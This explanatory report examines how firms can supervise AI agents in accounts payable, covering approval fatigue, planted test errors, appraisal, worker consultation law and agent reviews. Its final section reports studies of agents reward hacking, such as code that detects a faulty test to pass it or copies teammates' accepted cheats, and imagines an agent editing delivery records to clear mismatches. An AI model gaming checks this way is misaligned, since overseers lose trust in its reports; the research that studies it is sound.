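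The pattern may not carry over to accounts payable. Programmers can test code before releasing it, which Anthropic acknowledges makes software unusually easy to supervise, whereas a clerk has to stop a fraudulent payment before the agent makes it. The data also come from a single supplier, Anthropic, which used Claude to classify most of the activity. Its own checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 87% and 67% are upper limits.

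Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of its plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

A 97% approval rate could mean that reviewers are careless, or that only 3% of requests were bad and reviewers caught them all. To test whether reviewers catch bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

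Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which it made the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, so an approver handling her own company's money would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more worrying for the invented team, because its two approvers would each see about 50 cases in a working day.

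### Asking for fewer and better approvals

The difference between single actions and plans suggests that one remedy is to ask people fewer questions, each deserving more thought. If the supplier agent has to settle a disputed bill, a clerk could approve its plan before it starts and then any offer of money, instead of approving all six of its emails. However, users may have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show how well they spotted errors.

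*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides better evidence for selecting which cases people review. In its online fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of selecting their cases.

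This depends on the agent being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A fraudster tries to make a false invoice look ordinary, so the agent may be very confident that it is genuine. The team would still need its random checks, and a person would still decide anything on the reserved list.

An automated first check can do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both would have caught 943. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out, the automated check alone let 11% through. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

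Many useful first checks on invoices need no AI. A script can compare bank details with the supplier's file and look for duplicate invoice numbers, and it won't share the weaknesses of the agents' underlying model. But a good first check also makes the remaining errors rarer. If it removes 89% of errors from a queue in which 5% of invoices are wrong, only 0.55% are wrong afterwards, and the reward needed per caught error rises from €133 to about €1,212. People should therefore check what the script flags and a random sample of the rest, because rechecking everything would mostly waste their time.

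Efforts to make AI output easier to check have had mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people engaged more with AI output when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Cachon likewise expects anything that makes inspection faster or easier to improve results. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps, they missed small errors that had serious effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that redesigns its approval screen should therefore measure how many errors people catch, because asking whether they like the new screen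 could be misleading.

### Keeping approvers alert

The company can also plant invoices with known errors in the queue. Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for each planted error a checker corrects. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the company plants, so it no longer shrinks as the AI improves. If the team planted errors in 2% of cases and a check cost €4 and found 60% of them, the bonus would need to be about €333 to cover the cost of checking, whether the agent's own error rate was 5% or 0.5%.

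The paper proves this mathematically and tests it in simulations with survey and protein data, but the simulated workers behave as the theory assumes. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but not that they improve it, since each tester saw only one planted error.

Even without bonuses, planted errors are probably the best way to learn whether the approvals work. Forty a month would give each of the two approvers about 20 and take them roughly four hours combined. An approver who caught 12 of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, so the team should pool several months of results before drawing conclusions about anyone. The accounting system must block payment of planted invoices. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real mistakes, which are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The company should tell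 staff that it plants errors, and why, so that the first one they discover doesn't look like a trap.

Rewards for checking AI advice have been tested, although the task was identifying pictures. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 180 people identified 30 distorted images with an AI's advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus for each image they identified correctly on their own. In the third group, the bonus was 6p but applied only when the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and improved results, while the flat bonus led people to pursue it at the expense of good answers. Companies that want to reward checking should therefore do so on doubtful cases, and be wary of simple targets such as "invoices queried per week".

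None of these studies tests rotation for people approving an agent's work, though it is popular and sounds sensible. The drop from 17% to 5% during a session supports short sittings, perhaps 20 cases followed by different work. It is less relevant to swapping people between jobs each month, which would bring in a fresh reviewer but lose the clerk who knows that a particular supplier never changes its prices in March.

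Protected time hasn't been tested directly either, but the capacity calculation is a strong reason for it. The staffing plan should include the approvers' 200 hours, and their manager shouldn't fill those hours with other work. The company also needs a rule for what happens when the hours run out. With a limit of 2,400 cases a month, the next case would wait or go to an extra approver, and the agents could slow down until the queue cleared. The company would pay some suppliers late, but a manager could see those delays and weigh them against the cost of more staff.

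Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, recommend that companies track how often people overrule an agent. Their untested framework is for small and medium-sized firms, and its examples include an agent that checks invoices against orders and deliveries. An override log is easy to keep, but the override rate alone is hard to interpret. If 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong and approvers catch 60% of them, they will override 0.6% of all proposals. The same rate could come from an excellent agent with careful approvers or a poor agent with inattentive ones.

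The log becomes more useful if it also records which documents the approver opened, how long she spent, why she refused and whether she turned out to be right. Together with the planted errors, these records would show whether overrides are rare because there are few mistakes. They also show in detail how staff work, so the company should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

### Who takes the blame

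Some critics would say that all of this misses the approver's purpose, which is to give the company someone to blame. The manager with 36 seconds per invoice fits that description well, because the log shows that she approved each payment but not who gave her so little time.

This objection is right about many approval steps, but it isn't a reason to remove them, because somebody still has to be able to stop a bad payment. A named approver can do that if she has the means, but blaming her when she lacks them achieves very little. De Chiara, Manna and Singh reach a related conclusion about the law in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In their theoretical model, making an AI system's operators liable for its harm can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The same reasoning applies inside a company, where threatening the manager with a warning can't produce checks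 that she has no time to do.

To answer the objection, the company has to give approvers real power over the queue. An approver should be able to see the whole file and to hold a payment without first proving that something is wrong. If she does nothing, the payment should wait. Holding a payment shouldn't count against her in any target for prompt payment. She should also be able to pause the agent herself if the same error keeps appearing.

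The approver also needs a truthful way to record a partial check. Most systems offer only "approve" and "reject", so an approver who has looked only at the total has to claim she checked more than she did. The team could add a third option, "released without full check", which would require the name of the manager who authorised it. On a busy day the finance director might reasonably decide to release 300 small invoices unchecked, and the records would then show that the director made that decision.

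The same rule should apply when someone overrules a refusal. If a clerk holds a €40,000 payment and her manager wants it paid, the manager should release it under their own name, and the clerk's reason should stay in the file. After a loss, the company should look at how many cases the approver had that day, what she could see and what happened the last time she refused, before it considers whether she was careless.

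## Changing staff roles and consulting the people affected

An approver with protected hours and the power to hold a payment has a different job from the clerk who used to type invoices into the accounting system. If the company leaves job descriptions, appraisals and pay unchanged, it will soon be giving people poor ratings for doing what it asked. Staff also need a say before their work changes, and in some countries they have a legal right to one.

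### Who does what once the agents arrive

Before the agents were introduced, each member of the accounts-payable team handled about 833 invoices a month. Each now handles 167 harder ones, so measuring output by invoice count alone would show an 80% fall per person.

The company also has to work out how many hours the agents free. Suppose each of the 8,000 invoices that the agents finish alone used to take three minutes. That is 400 hours a month. New work uses up some of this time: about 13 hours for random checks, four for planted errors and 30 for the owners of the three agents. About 350 hours remain, or slightly more than two full-time jobs of 160 hours. (These figures are illustrative.)

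Staff can do this sum too, so the company should tell them early how it plans to use the freed hours. It could leave vacancies unfilled, take on more invoices, or give people time for disputes and training. Petzlberger (2026), presenting Austrian company studies for a research project by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found no mass layoffs due to AI. Instead, companies hired fewer people and sometimes moved existing staff to areas that were short of workers. Software took over repetitive tasks, while complex tasks expanded.

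Each job description should list the agents the person owns or checks and the hours this takes. The two approvers each spend 100 hours a month on reviews, which leaves 60 for everything else, so someone else has to take on some of their other work. Checking is also tiring. Rogelberg describes earlier BCG research in which software engineers who used too many AI tools felt overwhelmed and made more mistakes. Kropp's suggestions include grouping AI tasks into one part of the day and taking deliberate breaks. Breaks seem better for approvers, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

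### Counting supervision in appraisal and pay

Employers may expect staff to produce more because AI supposedly makes them faster, even when staff spend much of their time correcting its mistakes. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) gives this as one way AI can make work more intense. The simplest protection is to count checking the AI's output as work in its own right.

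An approver's appraisal could cover the planted errors she caught, her reasons for holding payments and the problems she reported. It shouldn't cover her speed or how often she overruled an agent, because she could improve either number by doing the job worse. A small difference in how many planted errors two approvers caught doesn't mean much, even over six months, because there are too few of these errors.

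The appraisal of an agent's owner could cover whether she kept the authorisation record up to date, followed up alerts and stopped the agent when necessary. Her rating shouldn't fall automatically whenever the agent makes a mistake, because that would give her a reason to hide mistakes.

If a clerk now releases payments that only a supervisor used to release, her job has become more senior. The company should regrade it, as it would after any other increase in responsibility. A higher grade also avoids the problems of paying a bonus for each error caught.

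### When an agent assigns or judges a person's work

Agents already have some control over people's work, because the cases they escalate go into somebody's queue. This does little harm if the matching agent sends each case to the next free clerk, or sends all invoices in Polish to the clerk who reads Polish. It can do more harm if the agent uses clerks' past behaviour to give the hardest cases to whoever complains least.

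The law treats these cases differently too. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, high-risk uses under the EU AI Act include allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A small change to how an invoice tool routes work could therefore make it a high-risk employment system, as would using it to score clerks. The team could avoid this by letting agents assign cases only by fixed rules written by a manager, and not letting them rate anyone.

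Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a Finnish news report, warns that employees may not know how a system is judging them, and that sometimes even their supervisor can't explain it. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, the most common concern about software that manages people was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. The second was that managers couldn't follow the software's logic.

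Staff who aren't approvers also need a way to contest what an agent does. A clerk who takes a supplier's complaint may be the first to learn that the supplier agent has made a mistake. She could report it to the agent's owner, who would log the problem in the authorisation record and reply within five working days. If they disagreed, the clerk could go to the risk owner.

She should also be able to correct any false impression the log gives of her work. It might show that she approved a €9,000 invoice in four seconds, but not that she had already read the whole file on paper. A manager should hear her explanation before drawing any conclusion.

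### A catalogue of workplace risks

Most lists of AI risks are too general to help someone redesign a job. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) started instead from 2,078 computer-based tasks across 209 job roles in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do at work. For each task, they asked an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to describe up to five ways an agent could cause harm, considering the agent's technical abilities, its dealings with people and its wider effects. The model also rated the severity of each harm and recorded whether the agent would be helping a worker or replacing one. This produced 8,356 scenarios.

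The researchers sorted the scenarios using an existing list of generative-AI risks, adding categories for those that didn't fit. They also included 222 reported workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of live agents. The finished list has 15 categories. The table shows five, with percentages for the 8,356 invented scenarios only.

| Category | Share of all scenarios | High or critical severity | Agent helps a worker |
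|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving wrong advice | 31% | 88% | 69% |
| Capability erosion, such as losing the habit of checking | 21% | 21% | 97% |
| Operational failures | 9% | 60% | 17% |
| Financial losses | 6% | 70% | 9% |
| Employment displacement | 1% | 93% | 1% |

Erroneous actions are the most common risk and have the most scenarios of high or critical severity, about 2,250. But operational failures have roughly twice as many critical scenarios as erroneous actions, and employment displacement has the highest proportion of serious scenarios.

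The percentages come from scenarios generated by one small model from 2024, and La Malfa and colleagues warn readers not to treat them as estimates of how often these things happen at work. They still conclude that most of the risks come from how people and agents work together. That conclusion is weakly supported, because they had instructed the model to look for such risks in every task. The 45 workers who reviewed some of the scenarios rated their plausibility at about four out of five on average, but they saw only about 100 of the 8,356.

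The list is more useful as a set of prompts for a team planning a change. In a test with 26 workers, it scored 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 5.46 for the list the researchers built it on.

La Malfa and colleagues propose separate safeguards for agents that replace people and agents that help them. An agent working alone needs hard stops, clear audit trails and a procedure for incidents. People working with an agent need the power to overrule it, a way to challenge its decisions, regular skill assessments, and work that involves more than approving recommendations. The accounts-payable team needs the first set of safeguards for the 8,000 invoices that agents finish and the second for the 2,000 that reach people.

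### Keeping skills and training juniors

In about 80% of the capability-erosion scenarios, people stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The concern predates AI agents. La Malfa and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* for the warning that people with a reliable system stop practising the skills they would need if it failed.

GPT-4o mini linked almost all of this loss to agents that help people, but this probably overlooks the effect on juniors. A trainee learns what a normal invoice looks like by handling hundreds of simple ones, but in this team the agents handle those alone. If companies also hire fewer new people, as Petzlberger found, in ten years they will have fewer experienced clerks to check the agents.

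Putting trainees straight onto approvals would be a poor substitute. In the experiment with medical scans, inexperienced readers usually got the rating wrong when the AI did. A junior clerk who has never processed an ordinary invoice is likely to miss the AI's mistakes too.

The team could instead reserve 300 simple invoices a month for trainees, who would process each one before seeing the agent's answer and then compare the two answers. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours a month and costs €1,200 at the earlier rate of €48 an hour. When a trainee and the agent disagree, a senior clerk decides who is right, so this also reveals some of the agent's mistakes. If the team picks the 300 at random, it might eventually drop its separate random checks, which cost €640 a month, but it should first find out how many errors trainees miss.

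Experienced clerks need practice too. Each could work through 30 invoices unaided twice a year to check whether they are getting worse at finding errors. The team could also switch off the agents for one day a year to see whether it could cope with an outage. An average day brings about 500 invoices, or 42 per person, which is manageable. La Malfa and colleagues recommend regular skill assessments but didn't test whether the assessments preserve skills, so the team should compare results from year to year.

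### When an employer must inform or consult

Employers' legal duties start at different points. Suppose the company also has a German subsidiary with a works council, the elected body that represents employees to management.

| Law | Trigger | Employer's duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | An employer is about to use a high-risk AI system at work | Inform the affected workers and their representatives | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
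| German Works Constitution Act, section 90 | The employer plans work procedures or workflows, including the use of AI | Inform the works council in good time and discuss the plans | In force |
| Same Act, section 87(1) no. 6 | The employer introduces or uses technology that can monitor staff | Obtain the works council's agreement | In force |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A digital labour platform uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them | Explain the systems and provide human review of significant decisions | The deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026, and most countries missed it |
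| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended by HB 3773 | An employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | Notify employees | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The matching agent shows how much the triggers differ. It only checks invoices, so neither the Illinois law nor Article 26(7) would require the company to tell anyone about it. But its log records which clerk handled each escalated case and when. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a paper from a German textile employers' association, explains that section 87 covers any AI system that could monitor performance or behaviour, even in theory. The German subsidiary therefore needs the works council's agreement even if no manager plans to read the log. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

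Other German rights begin earlier. The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *Betriebsratsrechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025) says employers must inform the works council about planned uses of AI and about staffing plans. The works council can also bring in an outside expert. Teaching material from Ruhr-Universität Bochum explains that when an employer introduces or uses AI, the law presumes the expert is necessary, and the employer can't dispute this.

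Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform people, but not to consult them. It is one of the high-risk rules that the EU postponed, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that these now start in December 2027. Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) wrongly presents the article as an existing duty to inform and consult. It is right, however, that national consultation duties stayed in place when the EU postponed its rules.

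The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery and taxi apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day that only four countries had met the deadline. In May, DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported that Germany was drafting its rules with no plan to extend them beyond platform work, so they wouldn't cover the accounts clerks. The directive is still a reasonable model for a company's own policy. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

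Some countries already give ordinary employees part of this. Employers in Spain must give workers' representatives information about algorithms, and employers in Portugal must inform each affected worker, according to Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*. Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to set a common minimum for all workplaces. The European Commission hoped to adopt its proposal in early December 2026, but the member states and the European Parliament would then have to agree on it.

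### The works agreement at GEA

GEA, a German engineering group, has a binding agreement on digital technology and AI. *Leitbild digitale Transformation* (I.M.U., 2026), a portrait by a union-linked research institute, describes how the agreement came about. The group works council, the European works council and management first wrote a statement of principles. Under these principles, GEA should design digital technology with both customers and employees in mind and use AI for specific purposes. The statement also covers skills, fairness, transparency and participation.

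The two sides then negotiated a group works agreement to make the principles binding for employees in Germany. The process began with mismatched expectations and frustration on both sides. The institute credits the process with a new standard of cooperation between them, though the institute is linked to unions and is likely to take a favourable view.

Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how the metalworkers' union IG Metall introduced AI to its own 2,500 employees. Employees first tried out AI together within a protected framework, and these trials became the basis for binding agreements. The rules are meant to allow more use of AI in some cases and prohibit it in others. Trying AI before agreeing on rules suits agents well, because clerks can say much more about a supplier agent after using it for eight weeks than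 after watching a presentation.

### Delay, cost and surveillance

Employers' main complaint is that consultation takes too long. BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, told the German parliament that section 87 shouldn't apply merely because a program could monitor staff. It blamed a 1984 court decision for that broad reading of the law and pointed to the many software updates companies have to handle. The problem is worse with an agent whose supplier changes the model every few months.

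A three-month delay would cost the invented team about €50,000 if its agents save 350 hours a month at €48 an hour, not counting any fees for outside experts. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, says that works councils often react defensively to useful tools simply because they are labelled "AI", and that Germany's highest courts have yet to settle many questions about section 87.

German employers and unions still have very different views on the role of works councils. In September 2026, dpa-AFX reported that employers wanted to restrict and speed up the councils' involvement in some cases, to give employers more freedom in crises and restructurings. A joint paper by the main employer and union federations covers AI's opportunities but, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), contains no common position on works councils' role.

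Workers worry about what managers will do with the logs. The logs that protect an approver after a loss also record how long she spent on each invoice and when she stopped for lunch. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an EU survey of small and medium-sized companies in which 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses of AI or similar software. They also cite research by Eurofound, an EU agency, that links such monitoring to strain and exhaustion. This doesn't prove that monitoring causes either, since stressful workplaces may monitor more, but staff have good reason to ask for limits.

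A works agreement can deal with both complaints. In the invented team, managers could see totals for the whole team but open a named person's records only to investigate a particular payment. Of the personal data in the log, only planted-error results would count in an appraisal. In return, the works council could let the company install an update without new talks if the update doesn't change what the log records about people or which tasks they do.

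A little evidence suggests that such bargains can work. In an OECD working paper, *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, workers, managers and works-council representatives at three German manufacturers discussed a simulated system for managing work. They agreed on a design they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano present this as a finding that consultation preserved productivity, but the working paper's abstract reports only what the participants thought.

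It also matters whom the company consults. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in the OECD's survey said they consulted workers, but that they mostly consulted managers. In accounts payable, that would leave out the clerks, who know which suppliers send confusing invoices and how long a disputed invoice really takes to settle.

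## Reviewing an agent's work

The clerks who know how long a disputed invoice takes to settle are also well placed to judge the agents' work. When they approve payments, they see one case at a time and may have to decide before the bank's cut-off. In a review, the company looks at a few hundred finished cases together and decides whether an agent should keep its authority, gain some or lose some. (All figures for the invented team in this section are illustrative.)

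### Setting the standard and choosing the cases

A company should write down what counts as good work before the agent starts. Otherwise, a manager who likes the agent can easily see an error rate of 3% and then decide that it is acceptable. The World Economic Forum recommends that people who know the work define acceptable performance. It also recommends recording the version and settings behind each test result, so that a good result from last year's model isn't counted in favour of this year's.

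The standard for the matching agent might allow errors in up to 2% of the invoices it finishes, and no forbidden actions. An error is anything a careful clerk with the full file would have done differently.

The team already checks a random 160 of the 8,000 invoices that the agents finish alone each month, and the review can use the same sample. A computer should pick the invoices, because a clerk in a hurry will tend to pick short ones. The team can check extra cases where a mistake would cost more, but it can't simply add the results together. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 invoices exceed €5,000. The team checks 100 smaller invoices and finds one error, then checks 60 larger ones and finds three. That looks like 4 errors in 160, or 2.5%. But large invoices are only 5% of the total, so the better estimate is:

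0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%

### Grading without knowing who did the work

People may judge work differently when they believe an AI produced it, as some managers did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Graders should therefore see the invoice, the order, the delivery note and the decision, but not who made the decision. The sample should include some invoices that clerks handled, or the graders will know that the agent made every decision. The agent's owner shouldn't grade its work, because a good result also reflects well on the owner.

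*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method at OpenAI to compare AI and human work on 220 professional tasks. Experts read a request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some models' work was also recognisable, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An invoice decision is mostly a code and an amount, so it reveals less about its author, but the supplier agent's emails would be harder to disguise.

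Two clerks should separately grade some of the same cases. If they often disagree about ordinary invoices, the company probably needs a clearer standard before it can reliably judge the agent's work.

AI graders are cheaper but no more reliable. The one Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much value AI produces per unit of energy, an AI grader matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be from about 55% to 84%. The company could use an AI grader to flag extra invoices for people to check, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate the error rate, especially if the grader runs on the same model as the agent.

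The review should also count the time staff spend fixing the agent's mistakes. Some of this time is easy to miss, such as the half-hour a buyer spends calming a supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejected.

### Comparing agents with people

Suppose clerks would make errors on 1% of simple invoices and 6% of difficult ones, while the agent would make errors on 1.5% and 10%. If the agent handles the simple invoices and the clerks the difficult ones, a monthly report would show error rates of 1.5% for the agent and 6% for the clerks, even though the agent is worse at both kinds.

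To compare people and agents fairly, the team needs both to work on the same invoices. It already has two sets of these, the simple invoices reserved for trainees and the practice invoices that experienced clerks do twice a year. The experienced clerks' results are the better benchmark, although the clerks may be more careful than usual because they know they are being tested.

Graders also reject a lot of good human work. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR asked four people who maintain open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI, most of which had passed automated tests, and 47 written by humans, which the projects had already accepted. The reviewers didn't know who had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. Measured against that 68% rather than 100%, an AI with a 34% acceptance rate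 has reached half the human level.

Even after this adjustment, the AI scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the reviewers. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so newer agents may do much better. But a company that counts every invoice passing an automatic check as accepted work could similarly overestimate how much of an agent's work is acceptable.

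### The measures and how they mislead

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted-work rate | Results accepted without repair ÷ results graded | A wrong cost code counts as much as a payment to a fraudster | Give the agent easier cases |
| Harm-weighted error rate | Harm points for all errors ÷ results graded | One rare, serious error can dominate it | Classify serious errors as minor |
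| Missed escalations | Cases the agent should have passed on ÷ cases it finished | Graders may overlook cases that happened to end well | Make the agent pass on almost everything |
| Needless escalations | Cases the agent could have finished ÷ cases it passed on | A case can look easy once a clerk has solved it | Make the agent finish doubtful cases |
| Cost per accepted result | Running costs and staff time ÷ results accepted in the end | It omits losses from errors that nobody finds | Charge repair time to another department |

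Suppose a wrong cost code counts as one harm point and a duplicate payment as 20. In spring, graders find five wrong codes and one duplicate payment in 400 invoices, which gives 25 points, or 6.25 per 100 invoices. In autumn, they find nine wrong codes and no duplicate payments in another 400, or 2.25 points per 100. The error rate, counting all errors equally, has risen from 1.5% to 2.25%, while the harm has fallen by almost two-thirds. That improvement depends on a single duplicate payment, so it could be luck. The company should fix the points before grading, when nobody knows which errors will turn up.

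The two escalation measures make sense only together, because an agent can easily improve one by worsening the other. Suppose graders find that the agent should have escalated 8 of 400 finished invoices and could have finished 50 of 200 escalated ones. The rates are 2% and 25%, which correspond to about 160 missed and 500 needless escalations a month. At five minutes each, the needless ones take about 42 hours of staff time. An escalation still counts as missed if the outcome is good, for example if the agent accepts a higher price without permission and the buyer later says the price was fine.

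*Joules-to-GDP* has a sensible rule for calculating cost per accepted result: the cost of every attempt counts, but only work at least as good as an expert's earns credit. For example, one agent might cost €0.10 per invoice and get 90% right, while another costs €0.30 and gets 98% right. If each repair takes ten minutes and costs €8, the first agent costs €100 to run and €800 in repairs for 1,000 invoices, or €0.90 per accepted invoice. The second costs €300 to run and €160 in repairs, or €0.46 per accepted invoice, about half as much.

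### How much a sample can settle

Suppose graders find no errors in 300 randomly chosen invoices. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore close to 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, but this shortcut works only when the sample contains no errors.

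Now suppose they find six errors in 400 invoices, or 1.5%. That looks comfortably below the 2% limit. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small percentages, gives the range of error rates reasonably consistent with the sample:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is 0.015, n is 400, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives a range of roughly 0.7% to 3.2%, so the agent could be well within the limit or well over it.

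A larger sample would narrow the interval but take longer to grade. If the observed error rate stayed at 1.5%, graders would need to check about 3,000 invoices to bring the whole interval below 2%, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each. The team's usual checks cover 960 invoices in six months, which would be enough only if they contained no more than ten errors.

The calculation also assumes that graders catch every error. If they catch 60%, as the clerks in the earlier example did, and they found six errors, there were probably about ten, a rate of 2.5%. Two graders working independently would catch about 84% between them. The team can use planted errors to estimate how many its graders miss.

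Errors may also cluster. If all six involve one supplier that changed its invoice layout, they aren't independent and the interval is misleading. In that case, the cause is probably easy to find.

### When to hold a review

Scheduled reviews take place at intervals set in the authorisation record, such as every six months for the payment agent. The team grades the sample from the whole period and repeats the launch tests to see whether the agent has become worse at anything. It also asks whether the company still needs the agent.

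Some reviews need to happen before that date. The World Economic Forum lists incidents, gradual changes in behaviour, and changes to an agent's tools, scope or authority as reasons to reauthorise it. It also wants organisations to record near misses, such as a duplicate payment that a clerk stops.

A change in the work is easy to overlook because the agent may stay the same. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that an agent can need different authority just because a task has reached a new phase, such as moving from drafting messages to sending them. If the supplier agent starts sending emails that a clerk used to send, its old test results are of little use in judging the new risk. Zhang and Zhang also warn that outside material can become part of an agent's memory. For instance, a supplier's email might become a standing rule to accept that firm's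 invoices without a delivery note.

Some changes don't need a full review. Zhang and Zhang propose deciding in advance which changes leave an existing permission in force, and suspending the permission when any other change occurs. For example, an organisation could specify in the authorisation record that the matching agent may receive a new supplier list without review, but not a new model.

A review after an incident should begin with similar cases. If the payment agent has drafted a duplicate payment, the owner could pause payments of that kind and check the last 50 of them. The team should not count those 50 in the ordinary error rate, because it chose them for looking suspicious.

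### Cheating that spreads among agents

Reviewing agents one at a time can miss problems that appear only when they work together. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six leading AI models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

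The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent might write code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each piece. The results below all come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

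| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after starting with an empty record | 32% |

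The 33% in the first round came largely from one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Catching the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

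Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, one warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The percentages may not carry over to office work. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Some agents may have copied the cheat because it was the only working method they had seen. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

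But choosing the right model may not be enough protection. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating passes between agents, and that a system can end up sending more tasks to the agents that cheat. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model in that study copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Something similar could happen in accounts payable. Suppose the accounting system marks an invoice "cleared" whenever its quantities agree with the delivery record. One copy of the matching agent finds a mismatch and edits the delivery record to remove it. At the end of the month, nine other copies read the cleared file and do the same. Each copy might have passed its own review. The World Economic Forum says more generally that agents that each meet the rules can still break them as a group.

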